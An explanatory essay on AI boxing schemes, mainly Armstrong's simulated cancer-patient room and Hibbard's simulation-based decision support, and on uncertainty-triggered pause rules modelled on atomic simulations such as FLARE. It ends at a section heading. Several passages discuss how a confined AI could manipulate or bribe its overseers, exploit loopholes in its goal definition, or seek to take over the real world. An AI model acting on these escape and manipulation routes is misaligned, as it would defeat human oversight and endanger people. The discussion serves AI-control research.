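# Confining AI systems to simulated environments that pause when predictions become uncertain

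## The idea and the concepts needed to judge it

Some writers on AI safety have proposed letting a powerful AI act only inside a simulated world. This world is a program, written by hand or learned from data, that computes what happens after each of the AI's actions. A test called a pause rule suspends the run when the program's predictions stop being reliable, so that people can step in before the AI continues. There is no public example of the complete scheme running on a powerful AI, though chemists and machine-learning researchers routinely use parts of it.

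Suppose an AI is designing a drug in a simulated laboratory. It picks the reagents, and the simulator computes what each reaction produces. At first the AI sticks to well-known chemistry. Then it tries a palladium-catalysed reaction that attaches an amine to an aromatic ring. The simulator has almost no data about this reaction, so the run stops.

Without the stop, the simulator would have returned a product anyway. *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this reaction, the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, first reported in 1994. A model trained on patents up to 1996, which included one example of the reaction, predicted the right product 5.2% of the time. Models trained on later patents, with many more examples, were right more than 60% of the time. On unfamiliar reactions, such a model can also output a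 molecule that any chemist would find absurd, and an AI working in the simulated laboratory would base its next step on that molecule.

### What people can do with a suspended run

When the simulation pauses, its operators can abort the run, which makes sense if the AI was heading towards something dangerous, such as a poison. They can also have a chemist inspect the reaction and the steps that led to it, since the chemist may already know the answer. Or they can do the reaction in a real laboratory, enter the result into the simulator and resume. A reader's comment under *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests aborting or experimenting, and presents the combination as a way to build an artificial scientist. Experimenting has a drawback that is easy to overlook, which is that it is the only one of the three options in which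 something the AI chose happens in the physical world.

Drug companies already use a modest version of this idea. They must check whether impurities in a medicine could cause mutations, and guidance from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules, accepts a software prediction as the initial evaluation when the daily dose of the impurity is 1 mg or less. The software also flags chemicals outside its "applicability domain", the region of chemical space where its predictions have a given reliability. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened for 18% of the impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017. Companies usually applied expert knowledge, doing so in 70% of such situations. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21%, tried another model in 6% and did nothing further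 in 3%. However, no AI was choosing these molecules, and an AI that searches for high scores is more likely to run into a predictor's errors than a list of impurities is.

### Boxes, physical and simulated

An AI box is a setup that cuts an AI off from ways of influencing the outside world. Armstrong's earlier paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* applies the idea to an "Oracle", a confined AI that can only answer questions by text. Some of its precautions are physical, such as a Faraday cage and no control over machinery with moving parts. Others limit information. For example, the developers might allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and reset the Oracle after each run to prevent some kinds of long-term planning. A clever enough Oracle could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Armstrong still thinks boxes are worth building, because they remove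 the physical escape routes and can be combined with other safeguards.

Supporters consider a simulated world a stronger box because it restricts the AI's goals as well as its exits. In the simulated room that Armstrong later described, the goals refer only to events inside the room, so in theory the AI has nothing to pursue outside it. Critics doubt that any box, including this one, can fully contain an AI. Even if it does, a drug that works in the simulation is useful only if the simulation models chemistry correctly, and the pause rule is meant to detect when the model may be wrong.

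### Three predictors that are easy to confuse

"The predictions became unreliable" can refer to three kinds of prediction. The simulator predicts the real world. The AI, which may have its own model, predicts its simulated surroundings. An outside monitor, either a person or another program, predicts what the AI will do next or whether its answer will be right. Any of these predictions can be accurate while another is inaccurate.

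An AI can learn to do well in a simulation that misrepresents reality. In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026) worked with REINVENT4, a program that learns to propose molecules that a set of property predictors will score highly. The predictors serve as the simulator. REINVENT4 learns very well what they reward, but its search can drift towards molecules unlike any in their training data, where high scores are unreliable. Only half of the apparent hits were true hits. When Medina and Janet either included uncertainty in the score or had the program learn less from molecules with uncertain predictions, the true hit rate rose to 0.75.

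Chess is the opposite case. A program that applies the rules of chess simulates the game perfectly, but a learner at the start of its training will still mispredict most of what happens on the board.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tested one way to build the monitor. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a language model's final answer would be correct from how its uncertainty rose and fell as it wrote. They scored the classifiers by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one small model, Qwen 2.5, the score was 0.807 on school arithmetic problems, high enough to give useful warning of wrong answers. The score on logic puzzles was 0.519, which made the monitor close to useless there, even though the researchers had trained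 a separate classifier for the puzzles.

A pause rule can catch different problems depending on which of these predictors it tracks. A rule tied to the AI's own surprise would rarely have triggered while REINVENT4 piled up high scores, but would have stopped the chess beginner every few moves.

### What more data can and cannot settle

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from always tails to always heads is equally plausible at the start. Two tosses give one head and one tail. The best forecast for the next toss is 50% heads, and a 90% range for the coin's long-run share of heads runs from about 14% to 86%. After 2,000 tosses with 1,000 heads, the forecast is still 50%, but the range has narrowed to about 48% to 52%. More tosses would add almost nothing to what we know about the coin's bias, but the next toss is still as hard to predict as it was at the start.

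Doubt about the bias is model uncertainty, which more data could remove (the literature calls it epistemic). The variation that stays however much data comes in is inherent randomness (aleatoric). If p is the chance of heads, the variance of the next toss splits into two parts:

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The left-hand term measures model uncertainty, and the right-hand term measures inherent randomness. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the same split for language models. After two tosses, the terms are 0.05 and 0.20. After 2,000, they are about 0.0001 and 0.2499. The total is 0.25 both times, so a pause rule based only on total uncertainty gives the same reading whether the coin is poorly or well understood.

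That matters because an experiment helps only with model uncertainty. If a simulator already has the right probabilities for a reaction, say 60% for one product and 40% for another, pausing to run the reaction is a waste. The simulator can draw an outcome at random and continue. If one of those outcomes is an explosion, people will want the run to stop, but that requires a rule about danger. Experiments also have diminishing returns. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the error in an estimate like the coin's bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

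The line between randomness and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its fall better than chance, so the same uncertainty counts as randomness in one model and as ignorance in another. This will happen often in a simulated laboratory. If yields depend on humidity and the simulator has no variable for it, they will look random. Repeating the experiment won't reduce that uncertainty, but measuring humidity might.

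### Calibration and disagreement

A predictor is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its actual error, so that about 90% of its 90% ranges contain the true value. Calibration describes many predictions taken together, so it doesn't guarantee that the one the AI is relying on now is accurate. A calibrated predictor can also be uninformative. For example, giving every fair coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated but doesn't help predict any particular flip.

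Calibration on familiar cases also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which are the cases a pause rule is meant to catch. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of the ranges from a model's past errors, formally guarantees coverage. But *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

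When that assumption fails, the stated uncertainty can be too high or too low, as two studies of models that predict the forces between atoms show. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026), calibration was much worse on unfamiliar systems and the uncertainty ranges were broader, which hints that the models were underconfident. In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), one uncalibrated measure was in some cases worse than random selection at finding the atoms with large errors along a reaction pathway. Recalibration corrected much of this problem, bringing the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error to 0.688.

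Model uncertainty is often measured by ensemble disagreement. Researchers train several models separately, say five, and use the spread of their predictions as the measure. Near the training data, all five have been fitted to the same facts, so they might put a reaction's yield at 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74%. Far from the data, little constrains their predictions, which might be 12, 31, 40, 66 and 85%. Not everyone defines model uncertainty as disagreement. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds that some researchers do, while others equate it with the number of models still plausible or with how well the training data support a prediction.

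The practical weakness is that models with the same gaps in their data can agree on a mistake. The impurity data of Amberg and colleagues show that agreement can mislead even between two quite different methods, one built on expert rules and the other on statistics. When both methods predicted that a chemical was safe, and the chemical was inside both domains, it still proved mutagenic in the laboratory about 8% of the time. Agreement roughly halved the risk, since 17% of the whole collection was mutagenic.

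### Rollouts

In a simulated world, predictions usually build on one another, because the AI acts on the predicted state and the simulator predicts the next state from there. A sequence of predicted steps in which each starts from the last is called a rollout. Chemistry needs long rollouts. Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* that a plan for making a molecule may chain a dozen or more reactions, each of which must succeed. Their own predictor ranks the right product first 87.2% of the time on a standard benchmark. If its errors were independent, it would get every step of a twelve-step rollout right only about 19% of the time.

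Assuming that errors at each step are independent is probably too optimistic, since a wrong product can mean the next prediction involves chemistry absent from the model's training data. But chaining predictions can also help. Bradshaw and colleagues found a group of reactions in which the same addition happens twice. Their model got 4.5% of these right when it had to predict the final product directly, and 49.7% when the first predicted product was fed back in as a starting material. Even so, twelve steps can each look acceptable and the endpoint still be wrong, so a pause rule that tests only one step at a time needs a strict threshold or some running total of uncertainty.

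### False alarms and missed failures

A pause rule can make two kinds of error: it can stop for a good prediction (a false alarm) or let a bad one through (a missed failure). Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that ten of 10,000 predicted steps are badly wrong, and the rule catches nine of them but also stops 1% of the good steps. It pauses about 109 times, and about 100 of those pauses are false alarms. People who have just approved thirty false alarms in a row may check the next pause less carefully.

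Something similar happens with impurities. Amberg and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviewers examined 519 of them, they changed 61% of the software's indeterminate results to "not mutagenic" and 11% to "mutagenic", and left 28% as they were. These results took up experts' time as false alarms do, though they weren't strictly false alarms because the software had not classified the impurities either way. Treating every doubtful result as positive would avoid the review but lead to unnecessary testing and delay medicines.

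Missed failures are worse, and harder to count. After one, the AI continues from a state that could not exist, and no pause shows where the error happened. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, warns that learned models "can fail silently", making confident but incorrect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. To estimate how often this happens, someone has to check steps that raised no alarm. Armstrong's Oracle paper recommends testing a random selection of the Oracle's answers, chosen only after the Oracle has given them, and this procedure could be applied here too. The steps checked should come from the AI's own runs, because an optimiser that drifts towards overrated molecules, as REINVENT4 can, will encounter more of the simulator's errors than a random sample of chemistry would contain.

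## Armstrong's simulated room and the rule for suspending it

Armstrong's original proposal, in the 2015 post *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, had no pause rule. He assumed a simulation so accurate that it wouldn't need one. The idea of suspending the run came from a reader, during an argument in the comments about whether an AI confined to a fixed simulation could invent anything.

### The patient in the room

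Armstrong starts with a very detailed model of a sealed room. The room contains one person, with enough food, air and entertainment for a month. It also contains programmable surgical tools, apparatus for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The AI sends commands into the room and receives information from it through fixed channels.

The simulated person has advanced cancer. People define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can, and the AI's goal is to make the patient meet that definition and output a record of how it did so. Armstrong thinks that in the first attempts the AI will probably find a gap in the definition and kill the patient. For example, if the definition required only a beating heart and no tumour cells, a heart on a pump would meet it. The people then close the gap, perhaps add some tools, and run the simulation again. Armstrong thinks that after a few rounds the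 AI is likely to find something they would recognise as a cure.

The useful product is the AI's method of treatment. Researchers study the AI's commands and their effects, then work out how to adapt the method to real patients. If the room is too crude for that, they can give the simulated patients different cancers and compare the AI's approaches, or demand one treatment that works on all of them. This would weed out treatments that exploit a quirk of one simulated patient, but not those that exploit a mistake shared by every patient, such as an error in how the liver is simulated.

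### How this differs from a locked computer

Because its goals refer only to the room, the AI should lack the reason to escape that an AI in a physical box may have. Written as a formula, its task is to choose the list of commands c that maximises

G(M(c))

where M is the program that computes what happens in the room and G is the score for the result. Neither refers to anything outside. Bribing a programmer or seizing more computers would not change the score that a given list of commands earns, just as it would not change the factors of a number. The AI also gains nothing by hiding a trick in its output for the researchers who will study it.

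Armstrong describes the design as a kind of inverse of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts on the real world but computes as though it were outside that world, while Armstrong's AI runs on a real computer but acts only on an abstract world.

All of this depends on the AI having that goal and no other. Armstrong suggests several ways to achieve this, including resetting the AI between runs, making it discount the future heavily, and making it indifferent to what later versions of itself achieve. These methods are easier to imagine working in a planning program with an explicit goal than in a language model, which learns from text about the real world and has no formula that specifies its goal.

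Another danger is that the AI might build a second general intelligence inside the room, perhaps to carry out the treatment. Armstrong would make the simulated patient obedient and rather dim, so that the AI has no need to manipulate the patient and can't use them for complicated work. A weak subagent with strict limits on its memory and speed could operate the equipment. People could also ask the AI whether the room's history contains a general intelligence, then change the room until the answer is no. Armstrong prefers asking to forbidding because a ban, unlike a question, gives the AI a reason to find loopholes in an imperfect definition of "general intelligence".

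### Where the suspension rule came from

The scheme needs a nearly perfect model of a person. Armstrong thinks this would take at least whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. For anything cruder, he concludes that "the issue of running it in an inferior model is unsolved". He offers two partial ideas, neither of which would show where the model is wrong. The AI could produce a limited subagent, which people would run in surroundings close to the ideal room and stop if anything seemed dangerous. Or the AI could return a broad category of strategies, which would presumably be less finely tuned to the model's mistakes than the single best strategy.

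One commenter raised the same weakness in a different way, arguing that an AI that can't update an inaccurate model isn't much of an AI. The commenter said that an AI given a simulation of blood flow, a tumour and a scalpel might become an amazingly good surgeon, but would never invent a new tool. Others replied that human inventors also work with a fixed stock of particles, and that the room could include a machine shop or even a *Star Trek* replicator. The critic then asked how an AI with a fixed model could use a tool it had just invented.

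The simulator could handle a new tool, because the tool changes the state of the room without changing its rules. If the AI grinds a piece of simulated steel into an unfamiliar shape, the rules for steel still determine how the blade cuts. The critic has a better case about discovery. A simulator can't produce a fact that its programmers left out and its laws don't imply. If the program can't represent a new molecule's effect on the liver, the AI can't learn from the simulation that the molecule destroys livers, however long it searches.

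In response, one reader proposed that the program simulate the room using known scientific laws and suspend itself if anything "strays too far into uncertain territory". People would then either abort the run or do an experiment and resume it. The reader also linked to a discussion of similar ideas on Lambda the Ultimate, a blog about programming languages.

The rule is two sentences long. The critic replied that it ignored the constraints of the conversation, and that an AI able to update its model might next work out how to manipulate the experimenters psychologically. Nobody asked how the program would recognise that its predictions had become uncertain. In Armstrong's later design, an AI shuts itself down when its predictions fail, but this tests the AI's predictions, not the simulator's.

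### One run, step by step

Suppose the AI treats the simulated patient with a drug, A, through a continuous drip. A liver enzyme removes the drug from the blood. The simulator starts with a simple law, common in pharmacology, in which the rate of removal is proportional to the concentration C. A more accurate law allows for the fact that the enzyme can only work so fast:

simple law: rate = V × C / K

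saturating law: rate = V × C / (K + C)

V is the enzyme's top speed, and K is the concentration at which it works at half that speed, here 40 milligrams per litre. Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1 + C/K, so the simple law overstates removal by the fraction C/K. If the operators tolerate a 10% error, the simple law is accurate enough up to 4 milligrams per litre.

The AI begins with a low dose. The simple law predicts a steady level of 2 milligrams per litre. At that level the law's error is 5%, and the run continues.

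The tumour barely shrinks, so the AI makes the drip ten times faster. The simple law now predicts 20 milligrams per litre, far outside the range where that law is accurate. The true level would be 40, because the enzyme is partly saturated. The simulator can switch to the saturating law and keep running, so leaving the range of one law should trigger a pause only when no better law is available.

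Next the AI goes back to the low dose and adds a second molecule, B, of its own design. The kidneys remove B, and the simulator's law for the kidneys is well within its range, as is its law for A at 2 milligrams per litre. But B also interferes with the liver enzyme, an effect missing from the simulator. Suppose B multiplies K by five. The level of A then climbs to about 10.5 milligrams per litre, more than five times the prediction, even though a check on each law separately would find nothing wrong.

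A check on combinations would find that the simulator has no data on A and B together and suspend the run. The operators would then go back to the saved state from just before the AI gave B to the patient. If B looks like a nerve agent, they abort. If it looks harmless enough to make, a chemist makes some, mixes it with A and the enzyme in a test tube, and measures how fast A disappears. The operators enter the result and let the AI continue.

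If they enter one measurement at one dose, the AI will trigger another pause as soon as it changes the dose. If they enter a general law for how B slows the enzyme, the simulator can handle many doses, but somebody has to decide, from one afternoon's work, how far to trust that law.

### What "known laws" would have to include

So to apply the rule, the program needs each law's equations, the conditions under which the law holds, an estimate of its error under those conditions, and some account of which other laws or substances can interfere with it.

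The error in the example was easy to estimate because a better law was available for comparison. When the simulator already uses the best known law, the estimate has to come from past errors or something like ensemble disagreement, and these are least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Combinations are harder still, because a room with 1,000 substances has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Chemists will never test more than a small fraction of them, so a program that paused at every untested combination would hardly run. It needs a theory of which combinations could matter, for example that two drugs may interfere if the same enzyme handles both. That theory would have flagged B only if someone already knew that B binds to the enzyme. If the theory is wrong, the simulation continues without warning, and this seems the most likely way for the scheme to miss a failure.

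The laws for everything in the room are in one sense already known, since quantum mechanics and electromagnetism govern the chemistry of the human body. But no computer can apply those laws exactly to a whole patient, so a simulator has to use approximations, and its predictions are uncertain mostly where those approximations fail. A slower, more exact calculation can therefore sometimes replace the experiment, as it already does in atomic simulations that pause for a quantum calculation.

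### Whether the real world gets back in

Another objection in the comments was that the AI might work out that people in the real world keep giving its patients cancer, and decide that the only lasting cure is to take over the real world and stop them. The reply was that the design already defines the AI's goal entirely in terms of the model and resets the AI after each run.

The objector wasn't satisfied and gave the example of an AI whose goal is to win an online shooting game. Although that goal is purely virtual, the AI might find out who its opponents are and harass them by name in the game's chat to rattle them and make them play worse.

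The online game is a good example, but its score depends on other players, who are real people, as well as on the AI's moves. In Armstrong's sealed room, the result depends only on the AI's commands. One commenter made roughly this defence, comparing the room to a very large formal maths problem and the AI to a program that searches for the solution. The same commenter admitted that whether anyone can build an AI that never infers its own world model is a separate question. A later comment argued that a learning AI will form its own models of the room, and that the safety argument requires that none of them extends to the outside world. A fixed search program could meet this requirement, but a self-improving AI might not.

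The defence looks sound for a pure search program in a sealed room. The suspension rule weakens it because each experimental result is an input from outside, which makes the room a little more like the online game. Experiments as a channel of influence also raise separate problems. The operators could restore most of the protection by treating each stretch between pauses as a separate run, with a fixed model and a freshly reset AI. But an AI that gets no credit for anything after a pause has no reason to try a promising reaction that the simulator can't predict, and the artificial scientist was meant to try such reactions.

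### Correction as a search for approval

Armstrong counts human testing and correction among the scheme's main advantages, since people are better at understanding a mistake afterwards than at getting everything right beforehand. Armstrong also warns against overdoing it. Each time people reject a result and run the room again, they select for results they approve of, and Armstrong does not consider approval safe to optimise.

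For example, suppose that out of every 100 treatments the AI might find, 97 have a flaw that reviewers notice, two have a flaw that they miss, and one is a real cure. The reviewers reject and rerun until something passes. Each rejection is correct, yet the treatment that finally passes is flawed two times out of three. More reruns won't improve those odds, but if the reviewers learn to spot one of the two hidden flaws, the chance that the passing treatment is flawed falls to one in two.

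A pause rule helps with some hidden flaws because it depends on the simulator's reliability rather than on what the reviewers like. It does nothing about flaws in the definition. For example, a simulator could predict with perfect accuracy that a patient will be alive, free of cancer and in a permanent coma, so the rule would not trigger a pause.

### Whether the patient can suffer

The first commenter on the post objected that if the simulated patient is conscious, Armstrong has designed a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted to not having considered this and promised to be more careful. In partial defence, Armstrong argued that cancer was only an example and there would be safer ones, that deliberate torture was very unlikely although a painful death was not, and that some people might volunteer if it meant a cure for everyone. The commenter accepted that "torture" was a loose word, but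 replied that the patient could face long periods of intense pain unless someone tells the AI to use anaesthetic before cutting.

The defence about volunteers is weaker than it seems, because the patient in the room is a copy of the person who volunteered. A faithful copy would start out equally willing, but it could change its mind during the first operation, and it has no way to leave. There would also be many copies, and Armstrong expects the early runs to kill the patient. If the patient is conscious, each gap in the definition may cause a death.

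The scheme needs an accurate simulation, which makes this worse because a whole-brain emulation is the kind most likely to have experiences. One option is to leave the mind out of the model. A commenter mentioned making the patient brain-dead, and for many treatments a simulated tumour, liver and bloodstream might be enough. The suspension rule makes this more practical because the simulator no longer has to cover everything. When the AI proposes a drug that could affect the brain, the program can stop and leave the question to people, who would have to answer it some other way.

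### Hibbard's decision support system

Three years before Armstrong's post, Bill Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposed a simulated world for a different purpose. Hibbard, who worked on weather visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, wanted AI designers to see what an AI would do before they built it. The simulation produces a set of possible futures, which the designers explore on a screen as they might a weather forecast.

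The system begins with a program that only watches. It receives a long record of human life, including people's conversations with many "surrogate" AIs, which Hibbard assumes to be safe and about as intelligent as people. From this record h, it picks the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

The left-hand factor is the probability that q would produce the record, and |q| is the length of q in bits. In Hibbard's example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 has a 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128, chance of producing the record 1, 0, 1. The other factor favours short programs, so a program one bit longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the record more than four times as probable. Hibbard proved that a computer can find the best program in a finite time, but not that it can do so in a reasonable time.

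The winning program becomes the simulated world. The designers put their proposed AI into it, with whatever goals they want to examine, and run the simulation many times because the world is partly random. They then look at the results and can compute statistics such as the health or wealth of the simulated people.

Hibbard says these futures don't have to be accurate. The AI under study plans with the same model that generates its surroundings, so the simulation shows the future that the AI expects to bring about. If the designers dislike that future, they have learned something about the AI's goals even if the model is wrong. This is why the system doesn't need a pause rule, unlike Armstrong's room, which has to produce a cure that works on real people.

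The drawback is that the system can't reveal accidents. If the model wrongly treats an industrial chemical as harmless, the AI will release it and the designers will see a healthy population in the simulation. They can use the system to reject a design, but a pleasant-looking future is weak evidence that a design is safe. Armstrong's post similarly recommends virtual worlds in general for finding out how AIs misbehave, but warns against releasing an AI because it behaved well in one.

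The designers might also fail to understand what happens in the simulation. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contrasts a self-driving car with an imaginary corporate AI that talks to everybody every day. The car's model of the world is a small part of what its passengers already know, so they can take over the driving. The corporate AI has a model of society too complicated for any human to understand, and the company's chief executive tells it to maximise profits. In a simulation, that AI might manipulate millions of customers without any single scene looking wrong. Armstrong's room, with one patient and a short list of tools, would be much easier to inspect.

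Hibbard also worries that an AI that works out it is in a simulation might try to bribe the people watching, offering to serve them if they let it act in the real world and improve its simulated one in return. To remove the motive, Hibbard gives the AI a utility of zero for everything after the simulation's end date and forbids anyone to look until the run is complete. By the time someone reads the offer, they can no longer do anything for the AI. Hibbard does not claim that this fully solves the problem.

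The ban on looking is incompatible with the suspension rule as the commenter stated it, because a pause brings people in partway through a run, when the AI can still gain something from them. People could treat each pause as the end of a run, with the drawback already described. Hibbard thought the users were the greatest danger anyway, since the mathematics doesn't prevent them from modifying the system to act in the real world on their behalf.

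## Atomic simulations that pause for a quantum calculation

Chemists and materials scientists already run simulations that stop when a learned model becomes too uncertain, get a better answer from a slower method, and then continue. Most of these simulations are small, often with fewer than 100 atoms, and no AI acts inside them. But they are the closest working version of the rule to suspend, experiment and resume.

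In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward in time by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and calculates the forces again. Simulating one nanosecond is a very long rollout of about a million steps, each starting from the positions the last one produced. The forces depend on the electrons, and the usual way to calculate them is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. A DFT calculation can take a minute or more even for a few dozen atoms.

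A machine-learned force field is a fast substitute for DFT. Researchers train it on DFT results, and it predicts the forces directly from the atoms' positions. Its predictions tend to be wrong when the atoms are arranged unlike those in its training data, for example when a crystal melts. Researchers used to deal with this by choosing thousands of training structures in advance. In on-the-fly learning, the program collects the data during the run, at the points where the force field needs it.

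### How FLARE decides when to stop

Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, introduced a program of this kind called FLARE. It works as follows:

1. The program runs DFT on the starting arrangement and fits a force field to the forces on some of the atoms.
2. The force field predicts the force on every atom, with an uncertainty for each of the force's three components.
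3. If all the uncertainties are below a threshold, the program moves the atoms and returns to step 2.
4. If even one is above it, the program runs DFT on the current arrangement. It adds the most uncertain atoms and their surroundings to the training data, refits the force field and continues.

No person takes part once the run has started.

The force field is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. With only one known case, the uncertainty of a prediction is given by

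uncertainty² = S² − (S² × r)² / (S² + n²)

Here r is the similarity between the new case and the known one, from 0 to 1, S is the uncertainty the model would have with no data, and n is the noise level. If S is 1 and n is 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.10 when the two cases are identical, about 0.61 at a similarity of 0.8, and 1 at a similarity of 0. FLARE uses the same formula with many known cases and measures similarity by comparing the distances within pairs and triplets of atoms.

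This is model uncertainty, and the threshold is usually one or two times the noise level. DFT gives essentially the same forces every time for the same positions, so the "noise" is mostly error that remains because the force field is too simple. For instance, FLARE ignores atoms beyond a certain distance and any interaction that involves more than three atoms at once. In the model, this error appears as inherent randomness, as unmeasured humidity would in the simulated laboratory. Setting the threshold relative to the noise means that the program runs a DFT calculation only when missing data is a bigger problem than the force field's simplifications.

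Vandermause and colleagues checked these numbers against the force field's actual errors. The fitted noise level closely followed the actual error as they varied the distance within which the force field took neighbouring atoms into account. They also trained a force field on a perfect aluminium crystal and tested it on crystals with one atom missing. Atoms near the gap tended to have the most uncertain forces, and most of the true errors fell within two standard deviations. An earlier on-the-fly method had to run DFT to find its error, because its internal error estimate didn't correlate with the true error.

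### Aluminium, a missing atom and silver iodide

In FLARE's first demonstration, 32 aluminium atoms start as a cold crystal. The threshold equals the noise level, and the program adds one atom's surroundings to the training data at each pause. It pauses often for about 30 steps, then much less, and makes fewer than 50 DFT calculations in the first 5 picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds). The researchers then melt the crystal by suddenly speeding up the atoms, and the program pauses often again while the force field is trained on the liquid. The whole 10-picosecond run uses fewer than 100 DFT calculations.

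The threshold also rose during this run, when the crystal melted. Forces in the liquid are harder to fit, so the fitted noise level increased sharply and raised the threshold. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid wasting DFT calculations. It would be worrying in a simulated world built to confine an AI, because the simulation would allow more uncertainty before pausing just as the AI entered a region that the simulator models badly. Operators could set a fixed upper limit on the threshold, but the simulation would then pause more often.

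In the much longer missing-atom run, the researchers removed one atom from an aluminium crystal and simulated a nanosecond, during which a neighbouring atom hopped into the gap every few hundred picoseconds. FLARE made most of its DFT calculations early and none after about 400 picoseconds. The run took 68.8 hours on a 32-core machine. Using DFT at every step would have taken over 300 times as long, or more than two years. The lack of DFT calculations after 400 picoseconds could have meant either that the force field was good or that the rule for pausing had stopped working, so the researchers computed the energy of a hop with DFT. The result agreed closely with the force field.

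For silver iodide, whose silver ions flow almost like a liquid when it is hot, Vandermause and colleagues set the threshold at twice the noise level. They raised the temperature 5 picoseconds into the run, and the next pause came at 6.121 picoseconds. They say the looser threshold contributed to this delay of about 1 picosecond, or roughly 1,000 steps. FLARE ran no DFT in that time, so the run provides no check on whether those steps were accurate. FLARE doesn't redo steps it has already accepted.

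The run needed only 39 calculations and produced a good force field. In simulations of 10,976 atoms, silver began to move freely somewhere between 400 and 450 kelvin, a range that includes the experimental value of 420. But the researchers ran these larger simulations with a fast tabulated copy of the force field, without pausing for DFT. They had used the pause rule only to train the simulator.

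Later versions can keep checking the uncertainty after training. Xie, Vandermause and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Molecular Dynamics from Bayesian Active Learning for Phase Transformations*, found a way to compute it at every step with little computation. They simulated compressing silicon carbide until its crystal structure changed. At that moment the volume dropped, the uncertainty spiked and the program paused for a DFT calculation, without being given the timing of the change in advance.

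### The ceiling on FLARE's uncertainty

The uncertainty in the formula above can never exceed S, however strange the new case is. To measure the effect of this limit, Vandermause and colleagues trained a force field on one aluminium structure whose atoms they had moved at random by up to 5% of the lattice spacing, the width of the crystal's repeating cube. They tested it on structures with displacements of up to 50%. Beyond 5%, the uncertainty correctly rose above the noise level. Beyond 20%, it was nearly at its ceiling and well below the actual errors. The most distorted structure had an average force of 28.6 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 0.50 in the training structure.

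FLARE would still have stopped in this test, because the ceiling was above the threshold. But the reading can't show how bad the prediction is, since a moderately odd arrangement and an absurd one give almost the same number. That matters if operators use the number to decide which pause to investigate first, or if the pause rule adds up uncertainty over a rollout. Refitting the force field after a pause can raise the ceiling, and Vandermause and colleagues stress the need to do so, but by then the run has already stopped. If someone set the threshold above the ceiling, the run would never stop.

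### Other measures, and how much pausing saves

Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies of how to choose DFT calculations. Some programs pause during a run, like FLARE. Others generate a large pool of arrangements first and then pick out the doubtful ones. The review describes four ways of measuring doubt:

| Measure | What the program checks | Main weakness |
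|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | How far apart the predictions of several models are, typically three to eight | Multiplies the cost of training, and sometimes tracks the true error poorly |
| Bayesian uncertainty, as in FLARE | How widely the forces could vary given the data so far | Can have a ceiling far from the data |
| Extrapolation grade | Whether the arrangement lies outside the range that the training data span | Usually limited to linear models, and gives no estimate of the error |
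| Distance in a learned representation | How far the arrangement is from the training data, as a neural network encodes it | No general rule for converting distance into error |

A pause rule for an AI could borrow the extrapolation grade's two thresholds. A grade above 1 means that the force field is extrapolating, and a grade above about 10 means that the arrangement of atoms is too extreme to trust even temporarily. A program can let a mildly unusual step pass and save it for later study, but stop at once for a very unusual one.

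The same measure provides a good test of whether it is better to stop on a warning or on a schedule. In a simulation of 128 lithium atoms at the melting point, a program that added a DFT calculation every 100 steps needed 1,500 extra calculations to postpone the simulation's failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds. A program that used the extrapolation grade needed only about 50 extra calculations and had no failures in half a microsecond. (Shapeev, one of the review's authors, also helped develop the grade.)

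Reductions this large are common. Chepkasov and colleagues report that a similar feature in VASP, a widely used DFT program, avoided more than 99% of the quantum calculations during training in a range of applications. Another program simulated melting aluminium with 500 quantum calculations in the first 25 picoseconds and only 69 in the next 225.

The safe threshold depends on what the simulation is for. In a separate test of the extrapolation grade, raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical error in the forces hardly changed, but the largest error rose. That increase may not matter to someone who wants the melting point of lithium, but it should matter to someone relying on the rule to catch one disastrous prediction. They would not be able to detect it from the average error.

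### When the models agree on a wrong answer

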